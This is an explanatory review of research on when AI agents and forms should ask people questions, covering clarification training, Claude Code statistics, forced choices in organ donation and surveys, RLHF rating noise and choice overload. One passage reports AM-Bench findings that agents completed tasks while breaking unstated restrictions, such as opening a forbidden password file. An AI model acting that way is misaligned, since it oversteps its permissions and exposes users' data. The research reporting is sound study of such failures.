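In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, researchers trained an assistant on simulated users and then tested it with 76 people. Participants were asked to recreate a picture by describing it and answering the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per round, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one. Their pictures were also closer to the target, and rounds took about 440 seconds instead of 534.

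Some of the saving came from putting more into each exchange. Questions were about 21 words longer and answers about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more words overall. Participants could also see the target picture throughout, so they easily knew what they wanted.

The assistant in this test asked a question every turn until the participant stopped it, so the study shows that training on simulated users can produce better questions for real users, but not that an assistant can tell when to ask. When the researchers let the trained assistants decide whether to keep asking simulated users questions, the assistants tended to stop too soon. They recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the missing detail than when they had to ask one question for each missing detail.

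### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives some idea of what happens with real users. It includes an analysis of about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. As tasks became more complex, Claude asked for clarification and users interrupted it more often, but Claude's questions increased faster.

Accounts of the study often repeat the phrase "more than twice as often", which refers to two different comparisons. According to the main text, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the list of major findings, as reposted by Kostov in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Claude Code stopped to ask on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Both findings can be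 true. A blog post by the software company Cosmic puts the figures for those tasks at 16.4 per cent of turns for Claude's questions and 7.1 per cent for interruptions.

When Claude stopped, it was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and clarifying a vague or incomplete request in 13 per cent. It was asking for missing passwords or access in another 12 per cent, and for approval, which people may come to give out of habit, in 11 per cent. When users interrupted Claude, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Perhaps Claude should have asked in some of these cases, but the figure also includes ordinary mistakes.

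Anthropic takes the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Features such as Plan Mode, which lets users approve a plan before the work starts, may also affect the numbers. Claude classified the reasons for stopping, and nearly all the sessions involved programming, where results are fairly easy to check. The data come from older models than those now in use. Above all, counting an agent's questions can't show how many it should have asked but never thought of.

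### Questions that an AI does not recognise as open

The value-of-information rule cannot help when the AI doesn't recognise that a question is open. An agent that sees only one reading of a request in effect gives that reading a probability of 1, so it expects to lose nothing by going ahead, and its default settles the question unnoticed.

To see how often this happens, Wen and colleagues took research questions from three existing tests and removed details such as the place, the period or the precise technical term. They gave the results to three research agents without any warning that something might be missing. This is how the agents responded to about 500 questions from one of the tests, after the researchers had removed every kind of detail they could:

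| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The agents did better on another test, where DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 showed no awareness in about half of cases, but they seldom asked there either.

On the test in the table, the answers' scores for covering the original question fell by 60 to 65 per cent. Yet where the researchers could check the citations, they found no significant drop in how well these supported the claims. In one example, the full question was about using a drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, the agent wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs. A user who received that report would see a well-sourced answer and little sign that the agent had chosen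 the subject.

In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that showed no awareness of a gap. That doesn't mean stating assumptions does harm. The researchers suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the worst gaps. Also, the main reason to state an assumption is to let someone read and correct it, and nobody in the experiment could do so.

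Some gaps in instructions are easier to miss than others. *AM-Bench* compared them in 20,160 runs, using five models in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with information and tools). When the instructions left out the goal, agents completed only 13.8 per cent of tasks. When the instructions left out the restrictions on what agents were allowed to do, agents completed 77.5 per cent, about the same as with full instructions. But none of these runs counted as a success, because every agent that completed its task had broken a restriction. For example, an agent might set the right permissions on a folder but open a forbidden file of passwords along the way.

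The benchmark held agents to restrictions that nobody had told them about, so a score of zero doesn't mean that they all behaved unreasonably. It is more telling that their questions would have helped so little. No one replied to the agents, so the researchers estimated the benefit of asking by giving each run that had asked a question the average result of the same model and harness with full instructions. On this estimate, replies would have raised the success rate by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when the restrictions were missing.

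A likely reason is that an agent can't continue without a goal, but it can finish a job without noticing that a restriction is missing. The share of housing is more like a missing restriction, because the AI can easily supply a figure and continue.

Vague wording can have the same effect. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a phrase like "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to spot.

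Whether an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software around the model. Averaged over the incomplete versions of the tasks in *AM-Bench*, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three. A company that changes the harness may therefore change which decisions reach its users, even if it keeps the same model.

One way to find unrecognised questions is to run the same task several times and compare the results, as Pu and colleagues did when they sorted their incomplete tasks. If the riverside brief produces plans with 40, 60 and 75 per cent housing, it has left the share open. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the brief specified the share, because a model with a strong tendency might write 60 per cent every time.

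Tracing where each detail came from could catch that case. Wen and colleagues checked whether the words in an agent's searches came from the user's question, from earlier searches or from documents it had found. When the question lacked information, more of the words came from none of these, so the researchers suggest using this as a warning sign. An AI could similarly check a finished plan by looking in the brief, the planning code and the site survey for the source of each figure. The 60 per cent would have no source, however many times the AI had written it.

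## What people's answers show when they are forced to give one

An agent that asks a well-chosen question still has to interpret the reply. Suppose the AI with the riverside brief refuses to draw anything until the council names a share of housing, and the council says 60 per cent. The council may have wanted 60 per cent all along, it may have formed that view only when the question made it weigh homes against open land, or it may have picked a number so that the work could start. The reply looks the same in each case, but the AI should rely on it much less in the third.

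Experiments can help separate these possibilities. If people have real preferences that an optional question doesn't reveal, requiring an answer should reveal more of them. If people are guessing, they should be unsure of their answers and may answer differently another day. If people form their views while answering, new information or experience should change what they choose.

### Requiring a yes or no on organ donation

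Organ donation looks like a clear case of people holding a preference they haven't recorded. In a 2019 survey, 90.4 per cent of Americans supported it, but only 49.9 per cent had registered as donors. Support has stayed between 90 and 95 per cent since 1993, according to a 2025 survey report from the federal health agency HRSA. Most Americans who register do so when they apply for a driving licence. If supporters skip an optional box there because they would rather not think about death, requiring a yes or no answer should lead many of them to register.

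A 2003 study by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein suggested that more people agree to be organ donors when they have to answer. The study asked people to imagine moving to a new state. Of those who could opt in, 42 per cent said they would register, compared with 79 per cent of those who had to say yes or no. But the answers had no consequences, and the two groups had only 54 and 46 members. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019) points out that the participants came from online bulletin boards and did not represent the population.

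Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, tested the same idea with real decisions. Between 2010 and 2016 they recruited 1,043 Massachusetts residents, about half in a laboratory and half online. Their software connected to the state's donor register, so anyone who signed up during the study became a registered donor. Some participants could tick a box to change their status or leave it blank to keep it. The others had to select one of two buttons, for being on the register or off it, before they could continue.

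Among the 377 people who were not yet donors, the required question did not raise registration. The rate was 2 to 4 percentage points lower than with the box, depending on the statistical adjustments, and the difference was far from significant. The margin of error allows for a rise of up to about 7 points, but not one of 37. The box did not do well just because people tick boxes without reading them. When the researchers put a box next to a statement that the participant was 100 years old, 2 out of 308 people ticked it.

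Kessler and Roth also collected records from state licensing offices. Three states had changed their forms during the period, and the researchers compared each with states that had not:

| State | Change to the form | Estimated effect on the registration rate |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2011 | From opt-in to yes or no | Down 1.9 to 5.4 points |
| New York, 2013 | From opt-in to "yes" or "skip this question" | Between down 1.6 and up 0.1 points, not significant |
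| Hawaii, 2014 | From yes or no to opt-in | Down 1.7 to 3.0 points, with only the larger estimate significant |

Registration fell in California after the state began asking for a yes or no, and it fell in Hawaii after the state stopped asking. Pooling California, Hawaii and New York gives an estimated effect of almost exactly zero. Registration trends in New York and Hawaii may already have been diverging from those in other states before the forms changed, so the separate estimates for those two states are unreliable. Still, an effect near 37 points would have been hard to miss.

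Few of the people who leave the box blank seem to be willing donors the form has missed. Most would say no if they had to answer on the spot.

### When a "no" is not settled

But many of those people would not say no every time. Everyone in the Massachusetts study had a licence or state identity card, so they had all had a chance to register before. When Kessler and Roth asked again, 102 of the 377 non-donors (27 per cent) joined the register, and only 6 of the 666 existing donors left it.

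Some people may have joined because they sensed it would please the researchers, although the rate was the same online as in the laboratory. Even allowing for that, a past "yes" predicted people's next answer very well, while a past failure to register predicted it poorly.

The answers also depended on what people knew. In the first wave of the study, some participants saw a list of the organs a donor can give. Non-donors who saw it were about 12 percentage points more likely to register, though the evidence for this was borderline. They also thought a single donor could save more lives, about 13 on average compared with about 10 among those who saw no list. Some of them appear to have been working out their view as they answered.

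### How a required answer turns silence into refusal

When an American dies without having registered as a donor, the next of kin can still donate the organs, so they may have to work out what the person wanted. Kessler and Roth asked 803 people online what the family should do in hypothetical cases. About 94 per cent said the family should donate if the person had registered, 38.1 per cent if the person had left an opt-in box blank, and 26.7 per cent if the person had selected "no" on a form that required an answer.

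These were strangers giving advice about imaginary deaths, and the same paper gives reason to distrust hypothetical answers about organ donation. But real families do seem to be guided by what they know of the person's wishes. The Institute of Medicine's *Organ Donation* (2006) describes a study of the families of 420 donors and non-donors, in which families who knew that their relative wanted to donate were more willing to consent.

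One of the paper's referees replied that the yes/no form records people's wishes more faithfully, because someone who opposes donation can say so clearly, whereas a blank box is open to interpretation. Kessler and Roth agree that this counts in favour of the form if the aim is to respect what the dead person wanted and not simply to obtain more organs.

This is a good reply on behalf of people who firmly object. It works less well for the undecided, who must either sign up to something they are unsure about or put a refusal on record. About the same share of people registered under both forms, so those who selected "no" on one probably wanted, on average, much the same thing as those who left the other blank. Yet the people advising the families were 11 points less willing to support donation when the form had required a "no". They were mistaking a difference between the forms for a difference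 in what people wanted, unless having to say "no" hardens people's opposition, which the study did not test.

Adding a third answer to "yes" and "no" would separate people who object from people who are undecided. New York's form offers "skip this question" instead of "no", which avoids counting undecided people as refusals but gives firm objectors no way to record their objection. Texas planned in 2005 to leave the record blank for licence applicants who did not want to decide, "instead of defaulting to 'No'", according to the Texas Medical Association's *Organ Donor Registry Bill Passed*. Kessler and Roth suggest adding "I am not sure" or "Ask me later" and then following up with more information. They did not test this, and they leave open whether it would increase or reduce donations.

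An AI agent could make the same mistake as the people advising the families. Suppose it requires a user to say yes or no to sharing her notes with a colleague, and she says no because she hasn't thought about it. If the agent records this as "does not want to share notes", it may later withhold them from people she would happily have shown them to.

### What happens when "don't know" is missing

Survey researchers have long argued about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered "don't know" to about half of them at random. Everyone could skip questions. People who weren't offered "don't know" left only 10 of 19,240 questions unanswered, while those who were offered it gave no opinion 15 per cent of the time.

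Permission to skip a question is a poor substitute for an explicit "don't know" option, at least on a screen. The Pew Research Center's *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* notes that people skip questions much less often online than when they speak to an interviewer. Even if users always answer an AI's questions, they may not always have a view.

The usual argument for leaving out a "no opinion" option is that it lets people avoid thinking. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) examined nine experiments from household surveys and found that the least educated respondents were the most likely to choose it. According to Elkjær and Wlezien, that work persuaded many survey organisations that offering "don't know" mainly discourages people from working out opinions they could have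 given.

The newer experiment suggests that this is true of some questions and not others. When "don't know" was an option, 38.5 per cent chose it on the federal estate tax, compared with roughly 6 to 13 per cent on subjects such as abortion and the minimum wage. It was the most common answer on the estate tax, although a majority appeared to want the tax abolished when the option was missing. People who gave an opinion on the tax were also much surer of it when "don't know" was available, as one would expect if the unsure had chosen that instead. One respondent, who had said "don't know" and was then asked the same question without that option, wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

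If a share g of people toss a coin between two answers, and the rest support a policy at rate s, a survey will record support of

(1 − g)s + g/2

If 40 per cent of respondents toss a coin and 70 per cent of the rest are in favour, the survey result will be 62 per cent in favour. Forced guesses therefore pull results towards an even split. The average pull across the eight questions was only about 1 percentage point and was not statistically significant.

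The shift was larger on some questions among people who knew little about politics. When "don't know" was available, 39 per cent of those in this group who gave an opinion wanted to keep the estate tax, compared with about half when it was not. By the formula, around nine in ten of them would have had to answer at random to produce a shift that big, so either some were using a rule of thumb or the estimate is too high. On three of the eight questions, the group did not shift towards an even split.

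Forced answers often do little harm in an opinion poll, then, because guesses in one direction roughly cancel guesses in the other. When an AI acts on a single user's answer, there are no other guesses to cancel a wrong one. Under the rule for when an agent should ask, (1 − p − e) × L > c, guessing raises e, the chance that the answer is wrong. If 38.5 per cent of users would guess between two readings, and half of them would guess wrong, e is about 0.19. With p at 0.7 and c at 1 as before, the harm from a mistake, L, would have to exceed about 9, instead of 3.3, for asking to be worthwhile.

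### Preferences that people form while answering

An answer can be unstable without being a guess. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "non-attitudes", answers from people with no opinion, from "constructed preferences", which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Both ideas come from older research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's earlier and later answers to the same question were only weakly related. Psychologists later found that people will choose one option over another and then give the rejected one a higher score.

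Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings that developers use to train AI models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses people prefer. In one set of ratings, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

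The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because they saw nothing in it to have a preference about. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. The answer about West could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have seen it differently each time. The researchers relied on their own judgement to sort the cases, and they chose all 44 for being inconsistent, so the proportions do not describe ratings in general. Carelessness may also explain some of the cases, although the team reports that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks.

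A constructed preference can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in three settings out of four has a weak preference for A, and that training a model on it can be reasonable. Answers that reflect a true non-attitude contain no preference for the model to learn.

Developers also can't assume that unstable answers will average out. In a second set of ratings of how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. It is still unknown whether a model trained on the remaining ratings would behave better.

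### Choosing a search engine without having tried the other

People can also answer sincerely, and with some confidence, on the basis of a mistaken belief about the options. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied this with American desktop users, 96 per cent of whom mainly used Google. Their final sample had 1,461 people. They assigned the Google users at random to several groups, including these:

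| What the researchers did | First response | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Asked people to choose a default search engine | 1.2% switched to Bing | Bing had 2.5% of the group's searches in the last week of the study |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 58% switched | 33% of those who switched kept Bing after choosing |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted | Bing had 46% of the searches of those who complied after two months |

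The group that only had to choose had 149 people, so 1.2 per cent is about two of them. Their answers suggest that almost everyone prefers Google, but a third of the people who had used Bing for two weeks kept it when they faced the same choice. Those who accepted the paid trial were probably more open to Bing to begin with, so comparing whole groups is fairer. In the final week, Bing had 22 per cent of searches in the trial group, including people who had turned the offer down, and 2.5 per cent in the group that only had to choose.

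When the researchers asked people from the trial group why they had stayed with Bing, allowing more than one reason, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got used to it. The first reason suggests that the trial corrected a false belief, and the second that it created part of the preference. When an AI tries to learn what a user "really" prefers, the answer may depend on what she has tried.

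Changing the default left even more people on Bing than the trial did, but revealed less about what they wanted. Of those who still had Bing at the end, 42 per cent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, while 38 per cent said they wanted to keep it.

Allcott and colleagues used their results to simulate several policies. Requiring Chrome users to choose a search engine would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 each a year, because many would keep using a search engine they liked less. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

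The study covered only desktop computers and people who take paid surveys, who may be unusually willing to change search engine for $10. Requiring a choice had only a small effect in the study, but this is compatible with the large percentage rise in Firefox use after Europe's browser choice screens. Bing's share also rose by a large percentage in the group that had to choose, more than doubling from 0.7 per cent.

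### What an AI may infer, and when to offer "not sure"

A forced answer shows what someone was prepared to say, given the options they had and what they knew at the time. That is usually enough for the AI to act on the question it asked. If a council says 60 per cent of a site should be housing, the AI can draw up a plan on that basis. It should be much more cautious about concluding that the council values homes over parkland and applying that to the next site.

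Asking people how sure they are helps only a little. In Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, people said they were fairly or extremely sure of 79 per cent of their answers about the estate tax, the question on which they chose "don't know" most often. An answer is better evidence if the person can give a reason for it or has some experience of the alternatives. Showing the council what different shares of housing would mean therefore makes its answer more reliable as well as easier to give. The AI should also record how it obtained an answer, so that "said no when required to answer" does not become "objects".

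"Not sure" is most worth offering when the subject is unfamiliar, when someone may later read the answer as a refusal, or when the AI can respond with something useful, such as an explanation or a trial. "Ask me later" makes sense if the decision can wait and the AI will ask again, preferably once the person has learned something new. Both are less suitable when people could easily work out what they want but would use the option to avoid the effort, as the employees who put off joining their pension plan for two years probably would have.

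Both options need a fallback. In a Dutch study that Steffel and colleagues review, people imagined living under different donation laws and could answer "I don't know". When the researchers counted that answer as accepting the default, consent was 64 per cent higher under a law that presumed it than under one that required people to opt in. When they left those answers out, it was 24 per cent higher. An AI that offers "not sure" should therefore tell the user what it will do if she picks that answer, and choose something she can easily reverse. For the notes, that would mean keeping them private for now and leaving the question open.

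## How the number of options affects the choice

Someone who answers "not sure" may have no view, or may have had more options than she could compare. An AI can write out fifty travel plans or site layouts almost as easily as five. Researchers have debated since 2000 whether long lists make people choose badly or not choose at all.

### The jam study and the attempts to repeat it

In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment at an upscale grocery store. They set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams and gave everyone who approached it a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more people, but 30 per cent of those who approached the table when it held 6 jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent when it held 24.

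In another experiment by the same researchers, people picked a chocolate from a selection of either 6 or 30. Those with 30 options enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group. When offered either a box of chocolates or money for taking part, 12 per cent of them took the chocolates, compared with 48 per cent of those who had seen 6.

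Other researchers struggled to reproduce these results. A version of the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket found no sign of overload, and neither did a laboratory test with chocolates. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled these with other studies, for a total of 50 experiments and 5,036 participants. It measured each effect in standard deviations, with a positive number if the longer list did harm and a negative one if it helped. The average effect was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

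The results varied more than chance would explain. Journal articles reported more overload than unpublished studies did, which suggests that journals had favoured overload findings because they were striking. Adding even more options to the longer list made no consistent difference.

### How real effects can average out to zero

Suppose half the customers in a shop already know what they want. When the shop goes from 6 products to 24, the share of these customers who buy rises from 50 to 60 per cent, because the shop is more likely to stock the one they want. Among the other half, the share falls from 50 to 40 per cent, because more of them can't decide. Overall, 50 per cent buy in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at the total will find no effect.

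The overall effect also depends on who is shopping. The larger range lowers purchases by 6 points if a fifth of customers know what they want, and raises purchases by 6 points if four-fifths do.

Some of the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled show this pattern. In one, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. The effect of the longer list was −0.36 for people who had an ideal chocolate in mind and 0.72 for people who did not. In another, with 6 or 30 pencils, the effect was −0.12 when the descriptions covered one feature and 0.81 when they covered six. Each figure comes from only 40 to 80 people, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

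### When a longer list does harm

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely. Overload is more likely when the options are complex (for example, hard to compare), when the task is difficult (for example, because time is short), when people are uncertain what they prefer, and when they mainly want to choose with little effort. The overall effect of a longer list was significant once the analysis accounted for these conditions.

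That doesn't really conflict with the earlier average of zero, which included both experiments that met these conditions and experiments that did not. The conditions are more useful than either average to someone designing a question.

Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, offered 652 people 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises, which they could also decline. The odds of doing an exercise were three to four times as high when people were offered several as when they were offered one. The researchers had expected anxious people to do worse with 16, because anxiety leaves less capacity to compare options. Instead, the more anxious participants tended to be more satisfied with their exercise when they had chosen it from 16, though the evidence is tentative. Perhaps people in distress have more to gain from finding an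 exercise that suits them.

### Why a simple comparison can miss overload

The usual test asks whether more people choose nothing, or stay with a default, when the list is longer. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that this sets the bar too high. They put purchases from the six jams at 12 per cent, apparently counting everyone who passed the table. If people's liking for one jam had nothing to do with their liking for another, 24 jams would be like four separate tables of six, and the share who bought something should be

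1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 40 per cent

Purchases could then fall from the expected 40 per cent to 13 per cent without the usual test detecting any overload. The assumption is strong, since some people don't want any jam, but a longer list should usually suit more people.

In one experiment, the options were sums written out in words, so people had to do arithmetic to compare them. Participants saw either one or two options plus a default, or all twelve plus the default. On average, they took the default more often from the short lists, which, by the usual test, would indicate no overload. But they took it more often from the full list than from some of the short lists it contained. This suggests overload, because someone who prefers an option on a short list to the default has no good reason to take the default when the list grows.

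By a stricter test, overload began when people had just two options besides the default. Dean and colleagues designed the task to cause overload, so it doesn't show how common overload is. It does show that a study can fail to detect overload when it occurs, which may explain some of the zero effects in the meta-analysis.

### When an AI writes the list

An AI's questions can easily meet all four of Chernev's conditions. If the riverside AI combines eleven possible shares of housing with five building layouts and four routes for a path, it can draw 220 plans that differ in several ways. The council may have to vote that evening and may never have thought about the site, and it gave the job to an AI partly to save work.

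There is little direct evidence on how many options an assistant should show. The guidelines in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advise designers to avoid offering too many options but give no number. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), researchers cut the recommendations on a screen from six to four after people in a pilot said six overwhelmed them. Each recommendation came with an explanation written by a language model, which added to the reading.

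People may accept longer lists from a chatbot than from other sources. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions with ChatGPT*, asked 440 Americans to imagine planning a trip to Kyoto and receiving suggestions from ChatGPT or from a well-travelled friend. This is how strongly they intended to visit the places, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Source of the suggestions | 3 places | 20 places | 70 places |
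|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.84 | 5.05 | 5.28 |
| Friend | 5.64 | 5.80 | 5.24 |

In a similar study, increasing the number of suggested places from 10 to 60 lowered an online travel agent's score from 5.16 to 4.36 but barely changed ChatGPT's. The researchers think people saw a long list from ChatGPT as a sign of accuracy. They ran the studies in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a novelty. Participants only had to rate the lists, not plan a trip from them, so the scores don't show whether people would have chosen well or read to the end.

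Having the chatbot narrow the options may not help. *ChatGPT for trip planning* reports five experiments in which travellers' use of ChatGPT to cut down its own first list had a negative effect. The paper recommends that people and ChatGPT share the decision.

### What shortlists, groups and tables leave out

A shortlist can greatly improve decisions when everyone agrees on what counts as better. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they put out a forest fire one square at a time. An AI scored every burning square and let the player choose only among those that scored close to the best. The researchers varied how close a score had to be. With the best cutoff, players did about 30 per cent better than players who could choose any square, and about 2 per cent better than the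 AI alone.

The AI could safely remove squares because the game had one set aim, to save as many trees as possible. With an open question, people may disagree about the aim, so an AI that removes low-scoring options has to rely on somebody's view of what should score well.

Screening can also make people less careful. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, tracked people's eyes while they chose among 6 to 24 posters. In one experiment, with 28 people, some sets were built around posters the participants had bookmarked earlier. Participants chose faster from these sets, in 5.5 seconds instead of 6.3, but looked at a smaller share of the posters and got no closer to the one they had rated highest. They enjoyed the choice more, but felt less confident and regretted it more.

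The screened sets were as long as the others, so the experiment doesn't show that shorter lists fail. In fact, people's choices fell further short of the best poster on the screen as the number of posters grew. But that measure leaves out any posters that weren't shown. With fewer options, people may pick the best one shown more reliably, but it may be worse than the best one in a larger set.

An AI that chooses for many people may also make their choices more alike. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people who chose from 150 options, such as films, with AI agents that chose on their behalf. The agents' choices were less distinctive and less diverse than the people's. An AI that draws up shortlists for many towns could have a similar effect, although the study did not test shortlists.

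Grouping keeps every option available. In one experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues review, a longer list lowered satisfaction only when it had no categories. But people infer from the categories which differences matter. If the AI sorts its 220 plans by share of housing, a councillor who cares most about the path will find the plans with her favourite route scattered across all the groups.

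The AI could instead ask about one attribute at a time, which makes each question easy but hides the trade-offs between attributes. Suppose the council ranks 60 per cent housing first, 40 per cent second, leaving the site vacant third and 80 per cent last. The AI asks whether more homes are better, and the council says yes. If the plans on offer have 40 and 60 per cent housing, the AI drops the 40 per cent plan and the council accepts the 60 per cent plan. If an 80 per cent plan is also on offer, the AI drops the other two, and the council rejects the 80 per cent plan and leaves the site vacant.

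An extra option led the council to choose nothing, although it would have been happy with a plan the AI had already drawn. Economists call this two-step procedure, in which people narrow their options and then choose from those left, a rational shortlist method. People may follow it without an AI's help. Dean and colleagues found that their data were consistent with a model in which people choose this way, but not with the standard model of choice.

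A comparison table shows the trade-offs side by side, but whoever makes it has to choose the columns. The feel of an open riverbank is harder to put in a table than rents or numbers of homes, so it may drop out of the decision. Adding columns doesn't fully solve this, because overload appeared in the pencil experiment when the descriptions covered six features but not when they covered one.

Another remedy is to recommend an option to look at first. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), a theoretical paper, models someone who fears spending effort on the wrong options. When many options look equally promising, this fear can stop her from looking at any of them, and a recommendation can get her started. The *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* suggest that an app might select the most likely option in advance, which saves reading but turns an active choice back into a default.

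### Cutting eleven shares to three

Suppose the riverside AI has drawn a plan for every share of housing from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. A council that compared every pair of the eleven plans would make 55 comparisons. If the AI shows only three plans, the council has 3 comparisons to make and can discuss them all in one meeting.

But the AI has now rejected eight of the eleven lawful answers before the council has said anything. It could have drawn up 165 different shortlists of three, and the council sees only one of them. The earlier formula for the loss from a mismatch, κ(s − d)² with κ at 100, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose each of the eleven shares is equally likely to be the council's ideal, and that it picks the nearest one on offer:

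| Shares on offer | Furthest the council could be from its ideal | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0 points | 0 |
| 20, 50 and 80 | 20 points | 1.3 |
| 40, 60 and 80 | 40 points | 3.4 |
| 50 only | 50 points | 10 |

Three well-spaced plans avoid most of the loss from having only one. If the burden of answering is 1 with three plans, as in the earlier examples, showing all eleven is better unless it raises that burden above 2.3. If the three are instead the lopsided shortlist of 40, 60 and 80, which rules out a park, showing all eleven is better unless the burden rises above 4.4. Both the number of plans and the AI's selection therefore matter, and the council can't judge the selection without knowing what the AI left out.

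Shares of housing are easier to handle than jams because they lie on a scale, so the council can name a number. The AI could draw three plans as examples, state that any share from 0 to 100 per cent is lawful, and offer to draw another. This keeps the comparison short without ruling out other shares. However, the council would still have to ask for a fourth plan, and a busy council may well settle for one of the first three.

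## What happens when people are asked again and again

A shortlist can make one question easier, but the riverside plan raises many. Once the council has chosen a share of housing, the AI could then ask about the path, the street lamps, the benches and every tree. Each question might take only a few seconds, but by the fortieth the councillors may be agreeing to whatever the AI suggests.

Making so many decisions may have worn the council out. In psychology, depletion is the idea that effortful decisions use up some mental resource, so people decide less well until they rest. Decision fatigue would be one result. If depletion is the cause, the forty questions would also make the council's next decision worse, even on an unrelated subject such as school buses.

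The councillors might instead have got used to the prompts. People respond less to something the more often they see it, which is called habituation. Habituation would not affect the decision about school buses, and a question that looked different might get the councillors' attention again.

Or the councillors may be behaving sensibly. If the first 39 suggestions were all fine, reading the fortieth closely is probably a waste of time.

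The remedy depends on why people stop paying attention. A break should help people who are depleted, and an unfamiliar format should help people who have habituated. Neither does much for people who have learned, correctly, that the prompts are nearly always harmless. The AI would have to stop asking harmless questions to get their attention.

### The Israeli parole study

The best-known evidence for depletion comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who stopped twice a day to eat. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session. The share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to its earlier level after the break.

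The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to refuse the prisoner's request. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 minutes for rulings in the prisoner's favour, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

This reasoning works only if the cases at the end of a session resemble those at the start. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the cases differed. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) reviews their objections. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and they were less likely to succeed. Lawyers with several clients chose the order of their cases and may have started with the strongest. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they accounted for legal representation, but they did not report whether it became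 smaller.

A judge who never got tired could produce much the same pattern, even if the cases came in random order. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) simulated a judge who has a time limit for each session and will not start a case that would run over it. Rulings in the prisoner's favour take longer, so fewer of them fit in just before a break. With five minutes left, the judge has time for only 12 per cent of the favourable cases but 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones. About 13 per cent of the cases the judge can still finish therefore end favourably, compared with 36 per cent of all cases. The longer cases then open the next session, which raises the success rate after the break.

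The simulation works only if the judge can estimate roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues report that the real judges knew no details in advance, though they might have been able to guess from the thickness of the file. The simulation therefore shows that a judge who isn't tired could produce the decline, but it doesn't prove that the real judges managed their time this way.

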